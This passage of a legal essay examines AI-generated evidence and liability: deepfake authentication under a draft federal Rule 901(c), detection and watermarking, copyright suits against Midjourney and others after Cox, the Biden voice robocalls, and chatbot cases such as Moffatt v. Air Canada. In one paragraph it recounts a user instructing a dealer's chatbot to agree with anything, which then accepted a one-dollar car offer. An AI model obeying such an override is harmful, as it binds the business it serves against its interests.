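A presumption like this is fair only if the other side has a realistic chance of finding evidence of faults. Castleton had his branch's records, but Fujitsu had the log of known errors. In 2019, after about 550 people had sued together and obtained far more of Fujitsu's records, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024.

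The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew about the faults, and prosecutors who hide evidence could have got around section 69 too. But a duty to prove that Horizon worked would at least have required somebody to look at the error log before each trial.

Between January and April 2025 the Ministry of Justice sought views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It distinguished evidence that software generates, including AI output, from material that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages, and proposed no change for recorded material. This distinction resembles Roth's between computer-generated conclusions and other output. Enhanced footage like Puloka's would fit both categories.

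Language models weaken the presumption in a way that Horizon did not. Horizon reported false shortfalls because it had bugs. A language model that adds a second driver to a witness's account may have no fault, because its developers built it to produce likely text. An English court could correctly presume that the model was in working order and still have no reason to believe there was a second driver.

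## Proving that a recording is real

A model that generates video can work perfectly and still show something that never happened. Courts have long trusted recordings, sometimes more than eyewitnesses, partly because a convincing recording of an event used to require a real event.

### Two ways to authenticate a recording

American lawyers usually authenticate a recording in one of two ways. In the first, a witness who saw the event testifies that the recording shows it accurately. For example, someone who saw two cars collide at a crossroads can confirm that a photograph shows how the cars ended up, even if a stranger took it. The photograph then mainly illustrates the witness's testimony, and the other side can cross-examine her about it.

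If nobody saw the event, the lawyer can instead prove that the camera was working. If burglars enter a shop at night, for example, the owner can testify that the security camera runs all night, that its clock was right and that he copied the footage himself. The footage can then prove the burglary without an eyewitness, so lawyers call this the silent witness theory. In federal courts it falls under Rule 901(b)(9), the provision about X-rays and computers.

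Both methods assume that a convincing recording needs a real event. There were always exceptions, such as Victorian photographs of ghosts and spliced tape, but forgers needed skill and usually had to start from genuine material. Now an unskilled person can generate a clip of a neighbour inside the shop. Proving that the shop's camera worked would not expose the fake, because the clip did not come from that camera. An eyewitness is a better safeguard, but someone who saw a real fight may honestly accept a clip that changes only who threw the first punch.

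Voice recordings are even more vulnerable to forgery because Rule 901(b)(5) lets anyone who has heard a person speak identify that person's voice on a recording, and a good clone will pass that test.

Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find a recording genuine, the same low standard it sets for other exhibits. This made sense when forgeries were rare, because a stricter rule would mostly have kept out genuine recordings whose owners could not afford an expert.

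### The video witness in Mendones

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a woman who seemed to be testifying for them. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was monotone and disjointed, her face was blurry and emotionless, and she twitched and repeated her expressions every few seconds. The real witness appeared in another exhibit, so the judge could compare the two.

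In September 2025 Kolakowski found that the video was a deepfake, a fabricated recording made with AI. The plaintiffs had presented it as real, unlike the makers of the Pelkey video, who had announced that theirs was AI-generated. She dismissed the plaintiffs' whole case and barred them from filing it again. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected the video was fake without proving it, and in November she refused.

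Her finding seems right, and a party that fabricates a witness can hardly expect to continue the lawsuit. But the faults that gave the video away came from the generators of that period. A judge who looks for twitching in a newer fake may not find any, and so may trust the video more.

### Genuine recordings that a party called fake

Tesla tried the opposite tactic in 2023, when its lawyers would not confirm that recorded interviews with Elon Musk were genuine because he was the subject of many deepfakes. The family of Walter Huang, who died in a crash while using Tesla's Autopilot system, wanted to question Musk about the interviews, in which he had praised the system's safety. Judge Evette Pennypacker, also in California, called Tesla's argument "deeply troubling" because it would have let any famous person disown public statements. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about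 the interviews under oath.

Other courts have been just as firm about unsupported claims of fakery. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but the federal court threw out the judgment. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show jurors how easily someone could fake a text message. The Fourth Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal because nothing connected the demonstration with the messages in the case.

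In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that Canadian judges should decide such claims on the rest of the evidence, rather than accept or dismiss them automatically. In the United States, an unsupported "deepfake" objection would fail in most federal courtrooms, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. Mitchell points out that professional rules already forbid lawyers to raise claims with no basis in fact.

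Judges therefore seem able to deal with lawyers who allege fakery without evidence. The existing tools are less useful when there is some evidence but not enough to settle whether the recording is real.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The federal advisory committee on evidence rules has drafted a Rule 901(c) for that situation. It works in two steps.

A party who objects to a recording must give the judge enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it. Rule 901(a) sets the same low standard for the party offering the recording. The objector must normally give notice before trial. If the objector's evidence falls short, the ordinary rule applies.

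If the objector succeeds, the party offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the committee's note, which Furman included in his May 2026 report, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at this stage, since a good fake may have fooled the witness too. If the judge admits the recording, the objector can still tell the jury that it is fake. The draft also covers items that normally need no witness, such as newspapers.

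The draft would matter most when the evidence for and against a recording's authenticity is evenly balanced. Such a recording now goes to the jury, but the draft would keep it out.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested listing eight kinds of fact that could support an objection. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) reports that they include missing metadata (the file's record of when and how someone made it), inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held it, and the other party's known use of generative AI. But many genuine recordings would match this list. A video forwarded through a messaging app may lose its metadata and pick up compression marks, and so many people use generative AI that using it is hardly suspicious.

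The draft also restores the distinction between human and machine, with an awkward result. The stricter test can apply if a forger clones a man's voice with generative AI, but not if the forger gets an impressionist to imitate him, however strong the evidence of forgery. The committee justifies the higher standard by noting that almost anyone can now make a deepfake cheaply. That explains why judges may see more forgeries, but a judge who already has good evidence of one has little reason to care how it was made. The committee is considering whether to cover all AI instead of only generative AI, but the stricter test would still not apply to the impressionist's imitation.

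### One voicemail under both rules

Suppose the customer disputing the cancellation fee is in federal court and produces a voicemail in which the company's billing manager promises to waive the fee. The manager swears he never left the message.

Under the present rule, it is enough for her to testify that the message appeared on her phone in March and that she recognises his voice from two earlier calls. Even a judge who thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the message is genuine would normally let the jury hear it. The jurors then weigh her account against the manager's denial.

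Under the draft, nothing changes if the company says only that anyone can clone a voice. But the company might give notice before trial and show that its telephone system has no record of the call, and that she has only a copy of the message, made two months after the date she gave. The judge would then probably infer that AI was involved, even without proof, because there are few other easy ways to make a particular man's voice say new words.

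She must persuade the judge that the message is genuine, and recognising the voice won't help her much. Her best evidence would come from her phone provider. If its log shows a forty-second call from the manager's own mobile, she will probably succeed, and the log will also explain why the company has no record of the call. If the provider has deleted the log and the original message, the judge may well exclude the copy, even though it could be real.

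The draft therefore makes the party offering a recording bear the risk that records have been lost, which is harder on a customer than on a company with an archive. Under the present rule, the opposing party bears the risk of a skilful forgery.

### Why the committee has held the draft back

By May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had worked on deepfakes at six meetings without approving a rule. When it began drafting one in November 2024, Judge Furman called AI evidence "a real problem" that would grow, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. But in 2025 the committee chose not to publish the draft. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee wanted a provision it could bring into force quickly if problems arose.

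It is waiting mainly because few judges have encountered the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those judges had seen it happen once. A majority nevertheless favoured a rule, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

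The survey is good evidence of how often federal litigants raise the issue, but much weaker evidence of how many fakes there are, because nobody challenges a fake that fools everyone. One judge's reply mentioned a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material. Prosecutors used it to obtain an indictment and later dropped the case without explaining why on the record. The fabrication came out in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. Brinsa found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had caught it. Nobody has established that generative AI was involved, so the draft might not have applied.

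Keeping a text in reserve also saves less time than it appears to, because the text would still need public comment and the later approvals. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who has proposed a rival rule, estimated that judges would have to wait three to five years for new tools, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and opened with a panel of specialists on deepfakes, including people from OpenAI and Meta, academics and a forensic expert witness. Nobody had reported a vote on the draft by early December.

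### Detection software

A detector with known error rates would be a better guide for a judge than a hunch, but how much a positive result proves depends on what share of the recordings it checks are fake. For example, a program might catch 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If 10 recordings in every 1,000 are fake, it will flag 9 of those and about 50 genuine ones, so a flagged recording is still probably real. If half are fake, about 95 per cent of the flagged ones will be fake.

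It would therefore be much more sensible to use such a program once the objector has produced other evidence, and a mistake to run every exhibit through it.

The harder problem is that a detector's error rate is measured only on the fakes in the test. A detector that did well against last year's generators may do badly against this year's, or against someone who alters a file to evade it. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, predicted at the October panel that there would be no scientific method for detecting AI images. Her work includes labels that record a file's origin, the main alternative to detection, but she was not optimistic about every kind of label either.

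### Records of origin

Some cameras and programs can attach a signed record of where a file came from. Under the Content Credentials standard, the device calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. If someone changes the file, its code no longer matches the signed one. A valid signature is good evidence that nobody has altered the file since the device signed it. It does not prove that the scene was real, since a forger can point a camera at a screen. The lack of a signature proves almost nothing, because most genuine recordings have none.

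Watermarks instead mark what an AI system produced. Google's SynthID puts an invisible pattern into images that its tools generate or edit. In November 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, posted a photograph of himself watching football with his father. SynthID and OpenAI's checking tool both flagged it as AI, and a note on the post still called it AI-generated. *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026) reports that the photograph was real and that Khanna had used AI to blur some family pictures. The tools had correctly detected AI editing, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the event.

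Anderson told the committee that each company runs its own watermarking system, that no universal check exists, and that watermarks will improve but will not become completely reliable. A forger can also choose a generator that adds no mark. Records of origin are therefore most useful to a party who has them, and courts should be slow to hold a missing record against anyone.

### Judge or jury

The remaining option is to keep the present rule and let jurors decide. Delfino (2025) argues that existing methods, such as witness testimony or metadata checks, may miss AI manipulation. She wants judges to decide authenticity instead, because studies are beginning to show that jurors cannot detect deepfakes.

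One reason to have a judge, rather than a jury, decide whether a recording is real is that a judge can spend weeks on the question before trial, order a phone company to produce its logs and give reasons that an appeals court can check. Jurors who have heard a man's voice make a promise may also find it hard to put the voice out of their minds, even if they decide that the recording is probably fake. Skill at spotting fakes is a weaker reason to prefer judges, who have the same eyes and ears as jurors. Devin Norder of Meta told the October panel that people in general cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media.

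The argument for letting juries decide whether a recording is real is that it may be the only evidence. If the customer has nothing else to show that the manager waived the fee, a judge who excludes the voicemail in effect decides who wins. The draft rule limits that power by requiring actual evidence of fabrication before the judge can take the decision from the jury, which seems a fair compromise.

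But many disputes never reach a jury. In most American family courts the judge alone decides the facts, and a state judge in Virginia has described family cases as a hotbed of fabricated images. A parent who faces a fake recording in family court needs affordable access to an expert and to the phone company's records, which no change to the federal rules would provide.

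## Who is responsible for what a system generates

Someone may be legally responsible for what a recording contains even when everyone agrees that it is genuine. If the internet company's AI agent recites a copyrighted poem or promises a customer something untrue, a court can ask whose act the output was without deciding whether the agent is more like a person or a tape recorder. It might be the act of the user who gave the instruction, the company that deployed the system, or the company that built the model.

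### Who presses the button

American copyright lawyers discuss this question as one of volitional conduct. A person can directly infringe copyright without knowing that the copying is unlawful, so courts needed a way to avoid holding liable every company whose machines handle a pirated file. In *Netcom* (1995), a customer of an internet provider posted a protected work, and the provider's computer copied it automatically. The judge refused to hold the provider directly liable when its system was "merely used to create a copy by a third party".

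The Second Circuit, in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), extended this reasoning to television. After holding that Cablevision's buffers did not make copies, the court had to decide who made the recordings that customers ordered and the company stored on its servers. The judges considered that Cablevision designed and ran the system and that the customer told it to record a particular programme, and they decided that the customer made the copies. Someone who presses the button on a home video recorder makes the copy, and the judges thought it made no difference that Cablevision kept the recording equipment in its own building.

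The television companies compared Cablevision to a copy shop that another appeals court had held directly liable for making course packs for professors. The judges answered that a professor makes a request to an employee, who then "volitionally operates the copying system", while Cablevision's customer gives a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. The distinction depends on whether a human or a machine responds to the request. By this reasoning, if the shop replaced its employee with a robot, the professor would become the copier without doing anything differently.

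The judges admitted that Cablevision was closer to the copying than the owner of a photocopier, because it chose which channels to offer. They still declined to hold it directly liable, partly because they thought contributory liability, which makes one party liable for helping another infringe, "stands ready to provide adequate protection to copyrighted works".

### Asking Midjourney for Chewbacca

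Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the first complaint includes as an example the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", which produced a picture much like Disney's *Star Wars* character.

In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Midjourney says that its users, not the company, prompt the tool to create images, and it lists volitional conduct among the issues for the court. Disney and Universal say Midjourney is blaming its subscribers for its own conduct. In their complaint, they compare the service to "a virtual vending machine".

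That comparison is better than the photocopier in one respect, because people bring their own books to a photocopier, but the user who typed "Chewbacca" supplied no picture of him. The likeness came from Midjourney's training. The legal scholar Pager argues that assembling a library of protected works and making it available for users to copy is itself a volitional act that justifies direct liability. Midjourney could reply that it did not choose Chewbacca by training on billions of images, just as Cablevision did not choose each programme on its channels. But Cablevision could not control what the channels broadcast, whereas Midjourney can block characters. The studios allege that Midjourney refused for about two months to animate some pictures of their characters, then removed the restriction.

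Midjourney's defence is also in tension with the US Copyright Office's view of the same software. In Jason Allen's case, the Office maintains that a person who writes prompts supplies ideas and that Midjourney determines the expression. On this view, someone who types "Chewbacca" contributes only a name, and the protected expression comes from Midjourney. Both positions can be right, because a person using a photocopier causes a copy to be made without being an author. Still, a judge who accepted the Office's view would find it harder to treat Midjourney as a machine that only carries out users' instructions.

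The Munich judges who ruled against OpenAI held the company, not its users, responsible for the song lyrics in the chatbot's answers, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training material. Suno tried to use this reasoning in its own defence. Conventus Law reports that Suno blamed GEMA for entering 338 prompts with full lyrics. That is a fair point about the words, but typing in a song's lyrics does not supply its tune.

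Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, made a similar argument in February 2026 against the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) quotes the company's claim that infringing answers result from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity". Perplexity is relying on *Cartoon Network*, but the customer in that case had ordered a particular programme, whereas someone who asks what happened in the Senate yesterday has not ordered a copy of any particular article.

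### The Supreme Court's limit on secondary liability

If the user makes the copy, the studios must show that Midjourney is liable for the user's infringement. That became much harder on 25 March 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider, had received 163,148 notices linking its subscribers' connections to piracy. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion, largely because Cox went on serving those subscribers.

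The Court threw out the finding of contributory liability. Seven justices held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. To prove that intent, they held, a copyright owner must show that the provider either actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but would have allowed other grounds for liability, including aiding and abetting. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seemingly rejected the standard of knowledge plus material contribution, which appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

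Midjourney has lawful uses, so the dispute is mainly about whether it encouraged infringement. In July 2026 it asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing that the studios had not alleged any encouragement. The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading a ruling about internet providers, which still allowed claims that a company had intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They are right that this kind of claim survives, but they need evidence of promotion. Midjourney's failure to block their characters would not be sufficient on its own, because the Court said that failing to prevent infringement is not enough. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

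ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspaper dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June. But in May, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld let the three studios' direct and secondary claims proceed against MiniMax, the company behind the video generator Hailuo. A contributory claim against the chipmaker Nvidia also survived a motion to dismiss. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the plaintiffs had pointed to scripts in Nvidia's toolkit that allegedly downloaded a dataset containing their books. Plaintiffs seem to have a better chance when they can identify a specific feature built for copying than when they complain about a whole service.

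*Cox* also weakens the reasoning in *Cartoon Network*. The 2008 judges could treat the customer as the copier with little concern because contributory liability was still available. A court that now follows both decisions may leave a studio with little remedy except suing individual users, which gives judges a reason to read direct liability more broadly. The studios can still claim vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not review. It applies to a party that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it. This claim looks stronger against Midjourney than the contributory one because Midjourney charges subscriptions and can filter its outputs, while Cox could not directly control what its customers did online.

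Midjourney both built its model and runs the service, but in one Chinese case different companies filled those roles. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website's operator liable for generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, although the site used another company's model. Other Chinese decisions have looked more closely at fault, including how much control the provider had over users' prompts and the output, according to *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026).

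### The calls in President Biden's voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters began receiving a call in Joe Biden's voice. It falsely suggested that voting in the primary would harm the Democrats in November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, planned the calls. He paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to make the recording, and Carpenter used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. Voice Broadcasting Corporation and Life Corporation provided the calling technology, and Lingo Telecom put the calls on the telephone network. The caller ID showed the number of Kathleen Sullivan, a well-known Democrat in the state.

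The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million for vouching for the number without properly checking it. Both penalties would also have been possible if Kramer had hired an impressionist instead of using AI. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges that included voter suppression. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

The League of Women Voters and three people who received the calls sued under the TCPA, among other laws. Kramer did not defend the case. The two calling companies argued that they had not "initiated" the calls, the word used in the Act's ban on artificial voices for home lines. National Law Review's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025) reports that on 26 March 2025 the court applied a test the FCC set out in 2013. Under that test, a company initiates a call if it physically places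 it or is so involved that it should be deemed responsible.

The court assumed that neither Voice Broadcasting nor Life had physically placed the calls, but still refused to dismiss the claims. Voice Broadcasting had allegedly helped Kramer refine the message and suggested a sham opt-out that told people to ring Sullivan's personal phone. Life had allegedly delivered thousands of the calls. The companies' argument that political calls to home lines need no consent also failed, because that exemption requires a real opt-out. The case against Voice Broadcasting seems stronger, because it allegedly helped decide what people heard, while any carrier delivers calls.

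The court also quoted FCC guidance that platforms cannot "blame their customers" for illegal calls they knowingly allow. A company's knowledge therefore matters much more in telephone law than it has in copyright law since *Cox*. But the ruling came three months before *McLaughlin*, and another trial judge may now read "initiate" more narrowly than the FCC does.

Nobody in the New Hampshire case sued ElevenLabs, whose software made the voice. William Lowry, a consumer in Virginia, has tried to hold an AI company liable. National Law Review's *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts* (2025) describes his complaint against OpenAI and Twilio, a communications company, over marketing texts from Fresh Start Group, which had obtained its phone numbers from Twilio. Lowry wants to represent everyone in the country on the do-not-call list who received marketing messages generated on an OpenAI platform without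 consenting to them.

The law firm behind the post suggests that OpenAI's theoretical exposure could exceed a trillion dollars, but it bases this on an anecdotal guess about how many messages the company's systems help to send. It also expects the proposed class to fail. The claim's more basic weakness is that texting someone on the do-not-call list is unlawful because of who receives the message, and the sender normally chooses the recipient, no matter who wrote the text. OpenAI would look more responsible if it knew what a particular customer was doing and helped, as Voice Broadcasting allegedly did. It might also look more responsible if its own agent had picked the numbers.

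### What a chatbot tells a customer

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered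 Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline barely developed its argument, but the tribunal was surely right. A chatbot has no money and cannot appear in court, so if it were held responsible for its own statements, nobody would pay.

American contract law had reached a similar position before chatbots were common. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent". Such a program can form a contract with a customer even if nobody at the company knew about it. The drafters' commentary treats the program as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results, because "the tool has no independent volition of its own". The drafters also foresaw that artificial intelligence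 might strain this view, and left courts to adapt. A federal law from 2000 also requires the program's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

A company may therefore have fewer excuses for software than for its staff. It can sometimes argue that a salesperson had no authority to make a promise, but that argument doesn't work for a tool, which has no authority to exceed. The main difficulty for the customer who was promised free cancellation is that the law was drafted with electronic records in mind, and it is less clear how far it covers a spoken call. An ordinary court would probably reach the same result by analogy.

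### Results that nobody chose

Asking whose act it was works well when one party plainly chose the result. Kramer decided what the Biden voice would say, so it hardly mattered that software generated the audio. In December 2023 a man instructed a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then offered one dollar for a large new car, and the chatbot agreed. He had in effect written the answer himself and knew it was not a serious offer, so he could not have held the dealer to it.

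Treating the user as the copier works less well when neither the user nor the developer expected the output. Suppose an illustrator asks for a cheerful dragon on a skateboard, and the model reproduces a dragon by a little-known artist. The illustrator has never seen the original, and the developer does not know it was among billions of training images. If pressing the button makes the illustrator the copier, she has infringed, though a court could reduce the artist's statutory damages to as little as $200 because the infringement was innocent. After *Cox*, the artist would struggle to win a contributory infringement claim against the developer, which neither encouraged the copying nor built a service useful only for infringement.

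*Cartoon Network* need not make the illustrator liable, since she never ordered a copy of a particular work. Pager's approach would make the developer liable, which seems fairer because the developer can search its training data for close matches and the illustrator cannot. But the developer's ability to prevent the harm does little to show that the copying was its act.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a case in which two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew and intended when writing the software, and it upheld the trades. This approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody who built or instructed the internet company's agent had any intention about cancellation fees. The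 employee's prompt limited discounts but did not cover cancelling, and the customer had not asked about it.

The usual answer is that the company must bear the loss because it decided to use the agent, profits from its calls and can restrict what it says. Section 9(3) in Britain similarly treats whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. This is a sensible way to allocate losses, but the company's liability depends on which legal claim the customer brings. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. An internet company that had tested its agent thoroughly might defeat a claim like his. It could still owe the customer free cancellation under their contract, unless she had also accepted written terms that said otherwise.
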